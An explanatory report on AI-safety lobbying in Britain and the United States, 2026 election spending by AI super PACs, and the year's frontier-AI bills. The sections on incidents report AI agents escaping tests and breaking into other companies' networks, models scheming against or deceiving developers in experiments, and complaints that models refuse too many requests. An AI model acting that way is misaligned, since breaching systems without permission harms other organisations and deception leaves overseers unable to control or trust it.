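Few legislators read AI research, so somebody usually has to bring researchers' warnings to them. Since 2023, a few nonprofits have done much of this work. They brief legislators and their staff, supply witnesses for hearings, draft bills and help voters contact legislators. Donors have also paid for specialists to work in congressional offices, and both sides of the argument spent heavily on candidates in the 2026 elections.

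ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, has described its methods in unusual detail. It began in Britain in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament and expanded to the United States in mid-2025.

### How a briefing works

García Martínez estimated in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80–85% of the British parliamentarians who met ControlAI were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One aide told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. A member of Parliament (MP) typically has three to five staff, who are mostly busy with constituents' problems, so anyone who can explain an issue clearly can have a lot of influence.

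García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, usually gives the 45-minute briefing with a colleague. She opens by showing the parliamentarian the 2023 extinction statement and its signatories, rather than by claiming that AI could kill everyone, because a stranger who makes that claim has to prove it. She then explains how AI systems learn from training and describes experiments in which models schemed against their developers. She uses polls and newspaper articles to show that the public cares. Finally, she asks the parliamentarian to support ControlAI's own statement and to suggest a colleague for her to meet.

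The method relies heavily on authority, which is understandable, since few MPs could judge the technical argument in 45 minutes. But a list of signatories leaves out everyone who declined to sign, so an MP could learn little about how much researchers disagree.

About a third of the parliamentarians García Martínez had met by May 2025 signed a statement containing the word "extinction", although staff and MPs had warned ControlAI that nobody would. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she recalls that the first ten supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and ControlAI's success rate eventually rose to about one in two. Trusted colleagues therefore probably influenced some of the later signatories as much as the briefing did.

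By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed. Ninety-three sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

The statement is milder than ControlAI's goal, since signatories don't have to think extinction is likely or support a ban. It says that scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority and that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and it asks Britain to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI.

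ControlAI also has an online tool for contacting legislators. Its leader, Andrea Miotti (2026), reported that more than 30,000 people had used the organisation's tools to send over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. These messages seem to have won few signatures directly. British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures. The messages may still have helped ControlAI get meetings. A burst of calls just before a vote, like the one against the moratorium in 2025, can also have a different effect.

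In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Sobel also introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, against developing superintelligence, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It was a private member's bill, a kind that rarely becomes law.

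### The comparison with eight British campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's recruitment with that of eight earlier campaigns, on subjects such as climate change, Palestinian rights and a referendum on leaving the European Union. They calculated that ControlAI had gained about 94 parliamentarians a year, or 31 for each of its roughly three staff working on Parliament. The People's Pledge, which wanted the referendum, signed up 87 MPs in its first year. Zero Hour, a small climate group, averaged about 45 parliamentarians a year.

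ControlAI's lead depends on who is counted. The People's Pledge total includes only MPs, while ControlAI's also includes members of the Lords and the devolved legislatures. ControlAI's 46 or so MPs in 16 months come to about 35 a year. That is the same rate as Zero Hour's 192 MPs in five and a half years, and well below the People's Pledge rate. The comparison per member of staff is also uncertain, because the authors estimate that Zero Hour had one or two people working on Parliament. That gives between 22 and 45 parliamentarians each, a range that includes ControlAI's 31.

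Even so, ControlAI did well for a group with no contacts and an unfamiliar subject. The campaigns chosen for comparison were well known and relatively successful, so ControlAI would probably have compared better with an average one.

The two assessors acknowledged that they were not independent. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI provided much of the data and commented on the draft. Torchbearer Community also says it took part in the wider campaign, working with ControlAI to send 140,000 messages to lawmakers.

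The main problem is that nobody assigned parliamentarians to briefings at random, and better data would not solve it. Those who accepted a meeting may already have been more worried than those who ignored the email, and all of them were being exposed to alarming news about AI. ControlAI could have contacted a random half of a list of parliamentarians in the first year and compared what the two halves said in Parliament. Researchers have tested other kinds of outreach to legislators in this way.

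lgonza and the co-author argue that ControlAI must have been a major cause because only in Britain had parliamentarians acknowledged the extinction risk so strongly. This is reasonable evidence for the signatures, which nobody else was collecting. It is weaker evidence about legislators' beliefs, since Senator Richard Blumenthal had spoken of human extinction in 2023, before ControlAI briefed anyone in Congress. The authors also recommend ControlAI as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. A count of signatures can't support that, because it doesn't show whether any law will change.

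### Few commitments in Congress

In about nine months of work in the United States, with little more than one full-time employee, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress in person (about 3%) and staff in more than 90 congressional offices (about a sixth). By August 2026, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* listed more than 125 supporters in Britain and more than 30 in Canada, but gave no number for the United States.

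Few members of Congress have made comparable public commitments. Apart from Ted Lieu's signature on the 2023 extinction statement, the main example is Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders's office announced the bill jointly with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and said it would also pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules. Sponsoring such a bill is a stronger commitment than the British signatories made.

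ControlAI had fewer staff in Washington than in London, but it asked more of legislators there. In the US it calls for a global prohibition, whereas in Britain it asks the government to keep an existing promise. It also refuses to support a moratorium on data centres, because that would not address the risk of extinction. This keeps its message consistent but excludes it from the most popular US campaign against AI companies.

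Some people who share ControlAI's fears doubt its strategy. One commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* thought it was still unclear whether demanding an immediate moratorium achieved more than building support for government testing.

### The other American groups

The organisations that appear most often in Washington have considerably different aims. MIRI wants an international agreement to stop superintelligence, while the AI Policy Network concentrates on tests for loss of control and on competition with China. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also works on more immediate problems, including children's safety and state laws. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* lists the AI Policy Network, ARI and ControlAI, but not MIRI, among the supporters of a 2026 bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems.

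Encode, which began as a student group, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety have worked more at the state level. Both officially sponsored California's SB 1047, and Encode also sponsored SB 53. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, partly to find out whether Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, had funded it. Encode said he had not.

The best-documented donor is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given millions of dollars each to MIRI and the Center for AI Safety. In October 2023 Politico reported that the foundation was also the main funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of fellows who work temporarily as technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. A fellow can influence a bill more directly than an outside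 lobbyist, because members of Congress rely on their staff to explain unfamiliar subjects and check drafts.

ARI is connected to the AI industry through its president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, who also helps lead Public First, a political network that gets much of its money from Anthropic. WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a related nonprofit, in February 2026. ARI has not always followed Anthropic's position. It called SB 53 inadequate as a federal standard after Anthropic had supported the law, though it published that criticism before the donation.

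### Whether donors manufactured the concern

Critics can point out that the same donors paid for several apparently separate sources of advice. Open Philanthropy has funded advocacy groups, fellows in Congress and AI Impacts, which runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. A senator who got the same warning from an advocate, a survey and a staff member might take them for three independent sources. The same people also appear in several countries. Miotti wrote that ControlAI's work had led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where the witnesses included him, a colleague, and leaders of MIRI and the Future of Life Institute.

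The worry did not start with donors. Alan Turing raised it in 1951, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about it. Politico reported in December 2023 that technology companies had also helped to fund staff in Congress, with Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others supporting another group of AI fellows through a scientific association.

Donors' money probably affects which worries legislators hear about. O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers name malicious use as their main worry far more often than existential risk, which a legislator who had met only ControlAI would not guess. The critics therefore have a good case that donors amplified concern about existential risk. Their case that researchers would not have had this concern without the money is poor.

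### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Critics also accuse AI developers of warning about disaster to win rules that protect them from competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. Sam Altman's 2023 proposal for licences is the obvious example, because a company with thousands of employees can get a licence more easily than a start-up can. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the belief that regulation entrenches established companies among the main views of the investors who oppose strict AI rules.

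The leading developers do not all act as though they expect to benefit from regulation. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and its president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to a network that favours light regulation. This is a weaker defence of Anthropic, which supported a California law based largely on its existing practices, because such a law burdens Anthropic less than a rival with worse practices.

The text of the bills is better evidence of which companies they favour than guesses about motives. SB 53 applies most of its duties only to large developers, so those duties fall on Anthropic but not on start-ups. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets the same minimum fine for companies of every size, which might well help the largest ones. But its sponsors are two of the industry's harshest critics, so a rule can favour big companies even if nobody intended it to.

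Some parliamentarians have told García Martínez that technology executives exaggerate AI's dangers to attract investment. Such warnings can make a product sound more powerful, and so more valuable. She calls this a fair concern, but replies that scientists such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio give the same warning, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. These are good reasons to take the warnings seriously without trusting the executives. Yet ControlAI's briefings also use the executives' signatures to impress legislators, and a signature that may be advertising should count for little as evidence on either side.

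### The opposing lobby

AI companies have far more lobbyists than the groups that warn about superintelligence. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists in 2024 at just four companies: 126 at Amazon, 90 at Alphabet, 65 at Meta and 18 at OpenAI. These lobbyists also work on taxes, privacy and other issues, so the count overstates the effort on AI. In Britain, lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and late 2025, and about one with ControlAI. However, ControlAI mostly sought out ordinary members of Parliament rather than ministers.

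The industry's main new tactic was to set up super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reported that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million. By April 2026, the group said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

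Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, set up a rival network. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic barred the related nonprofit from spending the company's own donations on elections. The nonprofit could still use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to the super PAC that spent heavily for Alex Bores, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

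Leading the Future's finances are also hard to follow. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's finding that the super PAC had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

The industry raised more money but spent less on candidates. Gage, using Transformer's campaign finance tracker, reports that the industry's super PACs spent $27.9 million, while those that favour AI safety or campaign against the technology companies spent $44.4 million. Sataua cites another tracker's total of $79 million for spending by all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.

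### What the races showed

The largest contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Public First supported Bores, the main Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, while the industry group Leading the Future attacked him and helped defeat him. But the winner, fellow Assembly member Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and Fortune (2026) reported that he promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI.

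The table gives Sataua's figures for that race and four in November.

| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Graham lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
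| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Flint lost |

Neither network's money clearly decided the November races. Democrats won control of Congress, according to Chow (2026) in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Gage notes that all 11 candidates targeted by two groups critical of the industry lost. That record is less impressive because Democrats had a good year and AI-sceptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats, according to Rouhandeh (2026) in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*.

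A high success rate can also be misleading. The AI groups copied the strategy of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

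Many of the advertisements barely mentioned AI. Fortune (2026) reported that those in the Illinois primaries mostly featured promises to resist President Trump and only occasionally alluded to the industry. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that Leading the Future's network praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Votes for these candidates are therefore weak evidence of what voters think about AI regulation, and even weaker evidence of what they think about superintelligence.

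South Carolina is a partial exception, because Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, made an issue of the industry's support for Graham by calling her "Data Center Darline". Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, criticised the super PACs and won his race for the state Senate. Candidates in both parties could evidently campaign against the industry's spending.

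The money was partly meant to scare other legislators out of sponsoring AI bills, and election results cannot show whether it did. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, enough to pay for its campaign against Bores twice more.

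## Incidents and new federal bills in 2026

In 2026, legislators who worried about losing control of AI could for the first time point to real events as well as forecasts and laboratory experiments. In April, Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at hacking for general release. Over the summer, three companies admitted that their AI agents had got into other firms' computer systems. Members of Congress responded with the strongest AI bills so far, but none had become law by early December.

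### Mythos and the White House

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave access only to selected organisations. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser, and could write working attacks that used them. Software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws by the announcement.

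Mythos had done what its users asked, and nobody had lost control of it. The fear was that criminals or foreign governments would soon have a similar tool. Still, Mythos supported one of the researchers' warnings, that a dangerous ability can appear before governments are ready for it.

Mythos came up repeatedly at a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable later that month. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told members that he didn't think AI would kill them, but that he wanted the government to put serious funding into safety research.

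Most of the other members asked about more specific worries, such as sexual images made with AI, federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and AI's energy use. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model might refuse to help the armed forces kill people because it judged the act immoral. This is also a worry about human control, though few safety researchers would use that example. Eric Burlison of Missouri compared one company's factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

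On 13 May, 35 House members asked the national cyber director for a plan to handle the large number of software flaws that such models would find. In their letter (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026), they described Mythos as a sign of broader progress. They wanted the government to watch for sudden jumps in what models can do, including in weapons research and AI research. The footnotes cite company announcements, government documents, news reports and think-tank proposals, but none of the researchers' public statements about extinction or loss of control.

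Nineteen Republicans and 16 Democrats signed. The signers included Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan, Ted Lieu, Nathaniel Moran, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, who later led most of the year's House bills on frontier AI. Mythos was a subject both parties could agree on, and the signers could ask for action on it without taking a position on superintelligence.

The letter put pressure on a White House divided over what to do, according to Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026). President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on 21 May. He postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order would make American companies less competitive, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains. An earlier draft of the order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web.

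*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order signed in private on 2 June, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. It defines those models by their hacking ability alone and says that nothing in the section on early access authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

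Ten days later the administration acted much more forcefully. The Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a general-use model of the same class. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so within hours it had to turn off both models for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June, after private negotiations.

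*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), by a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, describes this as a de facto licensing system, improvised from powers Congress designed for other purposes. The administration had spent months dismissing such security risks, but by June its officials were talking about balancing innovation with safety. In ten weeks, a hacking tool had changed White House policy more than warnings about superintelligence had in the previous year, though the changes mainly concerned hacking.

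### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Its 45 sections range from school lessons on AI to labour statistics. The parts on catastrophic risk would:

- give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, and make it a regulator
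- require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents
- create a system of independent auditors, which CAISI would license

Parts of the draft copy California's SB 53 almost word for word, but Bullock thinks a federal agency could make the same duties more effective. Under the Illinois law, for example, an AI company picks and pays its own auditor, so auditors who want business have a reason to be lenient. CAISI could write rules on conflicts of interest, set minimum standards for audits and revoke a bad auditor's licence. Bullock also identified a major gap in the draft, which did not clearly specify what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate.

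The draft also defined reportable incidents more broadly than the California and New York laws. According to FPF, an incident did not have to hurt anyone to be reportable, so a company might have had to report a harmless escape that California's law would not require it to disclose. But the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, which are among the clearest early signs of a loss of control.

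In return, the bill would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Supporters thought this covered only the three state laws on catastrophic risk. Bullock expected courts to read it more broadly and concluded that the bill would do more harm than good as written. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, also opposed trading state laws for a framework he found too weak.

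Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and had then tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that Mythos had motivated her to support the bill. Her statement is better evidence of its influence than timing alone, although a politician's account of her own motives is never conclusive.

The two offices had negotiated for months, and many of the draft's ideas came from state laws that legislators had written in response to earlier warnings, so Mythos does not explain what the draft contained. This fits John Kingdon's account of how proposals advance, in which a solution is already available when a new problem makes people want one.

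### Agents outside their test environments

At a House hearing in June 2025, Anthropic's Jack Clark reassured members that nobody had seen a model attempt blackmail outside an experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the network of another company, Hugging Face, without instructions to do so. Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged that their AI systems had entered other companies' systems.

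Legislators called these incidents a loss of human control. The Singapore Consensus defines the term more strictly, requiring that people have no clear way to regain control. None of the lawmakers' accounts suggests that the companies were unable to stop their agents, so by that definition the incidents were serious safety failures rather than a loss of control. They were still worrying, because the agents had done something harmful that nobody had asked for. Senator Bernie Sanders's office said OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover a breach involving more than 1,000 agents.

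The public learned of these events largely from the companies, so the events are an uneven guide to the danger. A developer that monitors its models closely and publishes what it finds may look worse than one that does neither.

On 23 July, Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's office, it would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. News coverage linked the bill to OpenAI's rogue models, but both sponsors had been worried for some time. Lieu, a Democrat, had signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Moran, a Republican, had asked at the June 2025 hearing about AI that does its own research. The incident probably gave them a good opportunity to propose a shutdown rule, but it is less likely to have caused their concern.

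If a company takes two weeks to notice that its agents have escaped, a kill switch that can stop them within seconds does little good during those two weeks. The rule would therefore need to come with monitoring and a duty to report escapes.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan also introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It took its rules for advanced models from their much longer draft, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it.

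It differed from the draft in two important ways, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation. It let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or use. Its preemption was also narrower, blocking new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models but generally leaving states free to regulate how people use AI.

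The July incidents may not be the reason for the new power to suspend a model. Bullock had asked for clearer enforcement in an article written in June, and Trahan's office had already said it might fix the problem. The incidents may have made the change easier to defend, but they can't account for the bill's main structure, which was seven weeks old.

Obernolte said the bill would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and give developers clear rules, and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised its focus on a few companies. Neither man cited researchers or an incident in the statements carried by Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Both presented the bill as a way to keep innovation going. With that framing, Republicans who had fought state AI laws could support oversight without appearing to have switched sides.

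One outside supporter, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, argued in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases that nobody could write a perfect set of rules and freeze it in place. Fathom favours a market of independent verifiers.

### From alarm to a proposed ban

Calls for action grew over the next two weeks. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) asked for an immediate investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which the signatories called a "historic inflection point". On 4 August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about the incident and the sudden order against Anthropic. Their letter, in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), called for a public framework set out in law.

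The senators used competition with China as an argument for regulation, although in 2025 it was usually opponents of safety rules who brought up China. They reasoned that customers might choose a Chinese model if Washington could turn off an American one overnight. They added that the company attacked by OpenAI's models had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because American models refused too many of the necessary requests.

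Sanders went much further on 10 August, when he asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development and threatened Senate action if they did not, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). He reminded them that each company had promised to stop if its systems became too dangerous to control. He cited the rogue agents and recent research in which scientists used AI to develop new viruses.

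Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. A person who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

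The bill's definition could cover products that people already use. According to the sponsors' summary, it includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a new model, Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the bill would outlaw a model that had just gone on sale. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but the text would need a higher threshold to make that distinction clear.

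The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify themselves or help design weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Researchers had already observed models deceiving people in experiments. The ban might therefore depend more on how much deception a regulator would tolerate in an ordinary chatbot than on whether superintelligence arrives.

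Sanders relied more on the companies' own statements than on academic experts. According to Roll Call, he told reporters that if the companies' leaders admitted to losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them carry on. The argument is effective because it doesn't require a senator to settle a scientific dispute. But executives had admitted to particular failures and to not fully understanding their systems, which is a weaker admission than saying they were about to lose control of a superintelligence.

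His office also quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another, including "We should obey collective". The agents' actions are much better evidence of danger than the alarming way they described them, because models learn to write from human text, including a great deal of science fiction.

### What AI company employees endorsed

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill by name. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety systems researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Fortune published both statements in an Associated Press story, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

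These endorsements went well beyond *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement in which employees of the leading companies called for the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. More than 1,200 employees had joined the call by August. Supporting that effort does not commit them to a permanent ban, so they may not all support the Sanders-Casar bill.

People who publicly support a ban on what their employer is trying to build take some professional risk, which makes their concern more credible than that of an executive who signs a one-sentence statement with no demands. Their forecasts could still be wrong, and the few who endorsed the bill may not represent most of their colleagues.

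The employers wanted the first federal law to be milder, even if they supported regulation in general. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

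### A crowded September

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the day that Sanders announced his ban. The act would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for organisations that use AI agents, according to Common Dreams. Both bills were responses to that summer's events, but Sanders's would have punished violations with prison.

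A bipartisan group of senators seemed closest to a deal. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce a bill the following week. By the next day, disagreement over how far to go had made that look much less certain (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). The draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

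The groups that had fought the moratorium found the last of these hard to accept. On 16 September ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders to keep strong state laws in place. They also wanted binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, and cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts in support. The Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety also signed. The institute and the center, whose 2023 appeals had relied on the authority of famous signatories, could now lead with actual events.

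John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who had asked in 2023 about a "berserk wing" of the AI community that might kill everyone, planned to introduce his own kill switch bill the same day. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that, according to senators, neither his bill nor those of Sanders and Hawley were advancing. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September.

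### Trump and "Super Intelligence"

Trump resisted calls for more oversight, even when they came from people who run AI companies. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He said he would call the technology "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. He also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was well ahead of China.

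A week later, an executive order made "Super Intelligence" the executive branch's name for AI in general. When Sanders proposed to ban superintelligence, he meant a future system that people could not control. In the administration's usage, the same words could mean banning software that sorts a company's invoices. Sponsors who want to regulate only the most dangerous systems now have to define the word in their bills and explain it in their speeches.

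Despite the new name, the administration was still putting pressure on the companies. By December, a White House body called the Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. California's legislature had dropped compulsory audits from SB 53 after companies objected. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the administration's approach already resembled a system of approval before release.

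Trump therefore opposed oversight in principle, but his officials practised a good deal of it. For companies, such oversight differs greatly from a statute. Congress would have to debate a statute in public and could give companies a right of appeal, whereas a president can change an executive policy overnight, as Trump did with Biden's AI order on his first day back in office.

### The three bills of December

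Jacobs and Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. They released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate the next day. There were then three serious proposals, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

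The MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model, a requirement close to what Sam Altman proposed to the Senate in May 2023. Independent organisations would evaluate the models.

The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards. It no longer preempts stronger state laws, which made it more acceptable to safety groups and state officials. Preemption had been Obernolte's main aim from the beginning, and dropping it probably lost the bill the Republican who had made it bipartisan. He was not among its formal sponsors, though Trahan said the two were still talking.

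Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill had no such standards and mostly did not cover internal use. The SAFE AI Act would also make a developer liable if its model took unintended action against someone else, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have a clearer route to compensation.

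The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight. These powers would in effect let CAISI forbid AI research done entirely by AI. For example, if a developer wanted thousands of agents to design its next model without human supervision, the agency could tell it to slow down or put people in charge of the work.

This provision is the best evidence that the warnings still influenced what legislators wrote. The summer's incidents, including the break-in at another company, would naturally lead to rules on security, reporting, shutdown and liability, but not to a speed limit on AI research. That idea comes from the argument that AI could improve itself faster than people can oversee it, which more than a thousand AI company employees had endorsed in July.

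The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, those measures would not have started until mid-2028.

### What the sponsors cited

The table lists the reasons that sponsors gave for the year's main bills, either when they announced them or in related statements.

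| Bill | Date | What the sponsors cited |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | 4 June | Trahan cited Mythos |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Obernolte cited rapid progress and catastrophic risk, but no expert or incident |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | The title refers to catastrophic harm; news coverage linked it to OpenAI's rogue models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 3 September | Company admissions, incidents, and the companies' old promises to pause |
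| SAFE AI Act (outline) | 19 November | Jacobs cited incidents; Beyer cited incidents and experts; Maloy cited neither |
| MONITOR Act | 3 December | In a September essay, Schiff cited experts, executives and rogue agents |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | By 4 December | In an article that week, Trahan argued that voters wanted guardrails |

Events and company statements are cited more often than independent experts. Jacobs, for example, complained that companies were setting their own rules even as their models escaped from tests and hacked other firms. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Beyer was the only sponsor of the SAFE AI Act to mention "the growing chorus of warnings from experts." He had already cited Geoffrey Hinton's warnings in earlier congressional debates.

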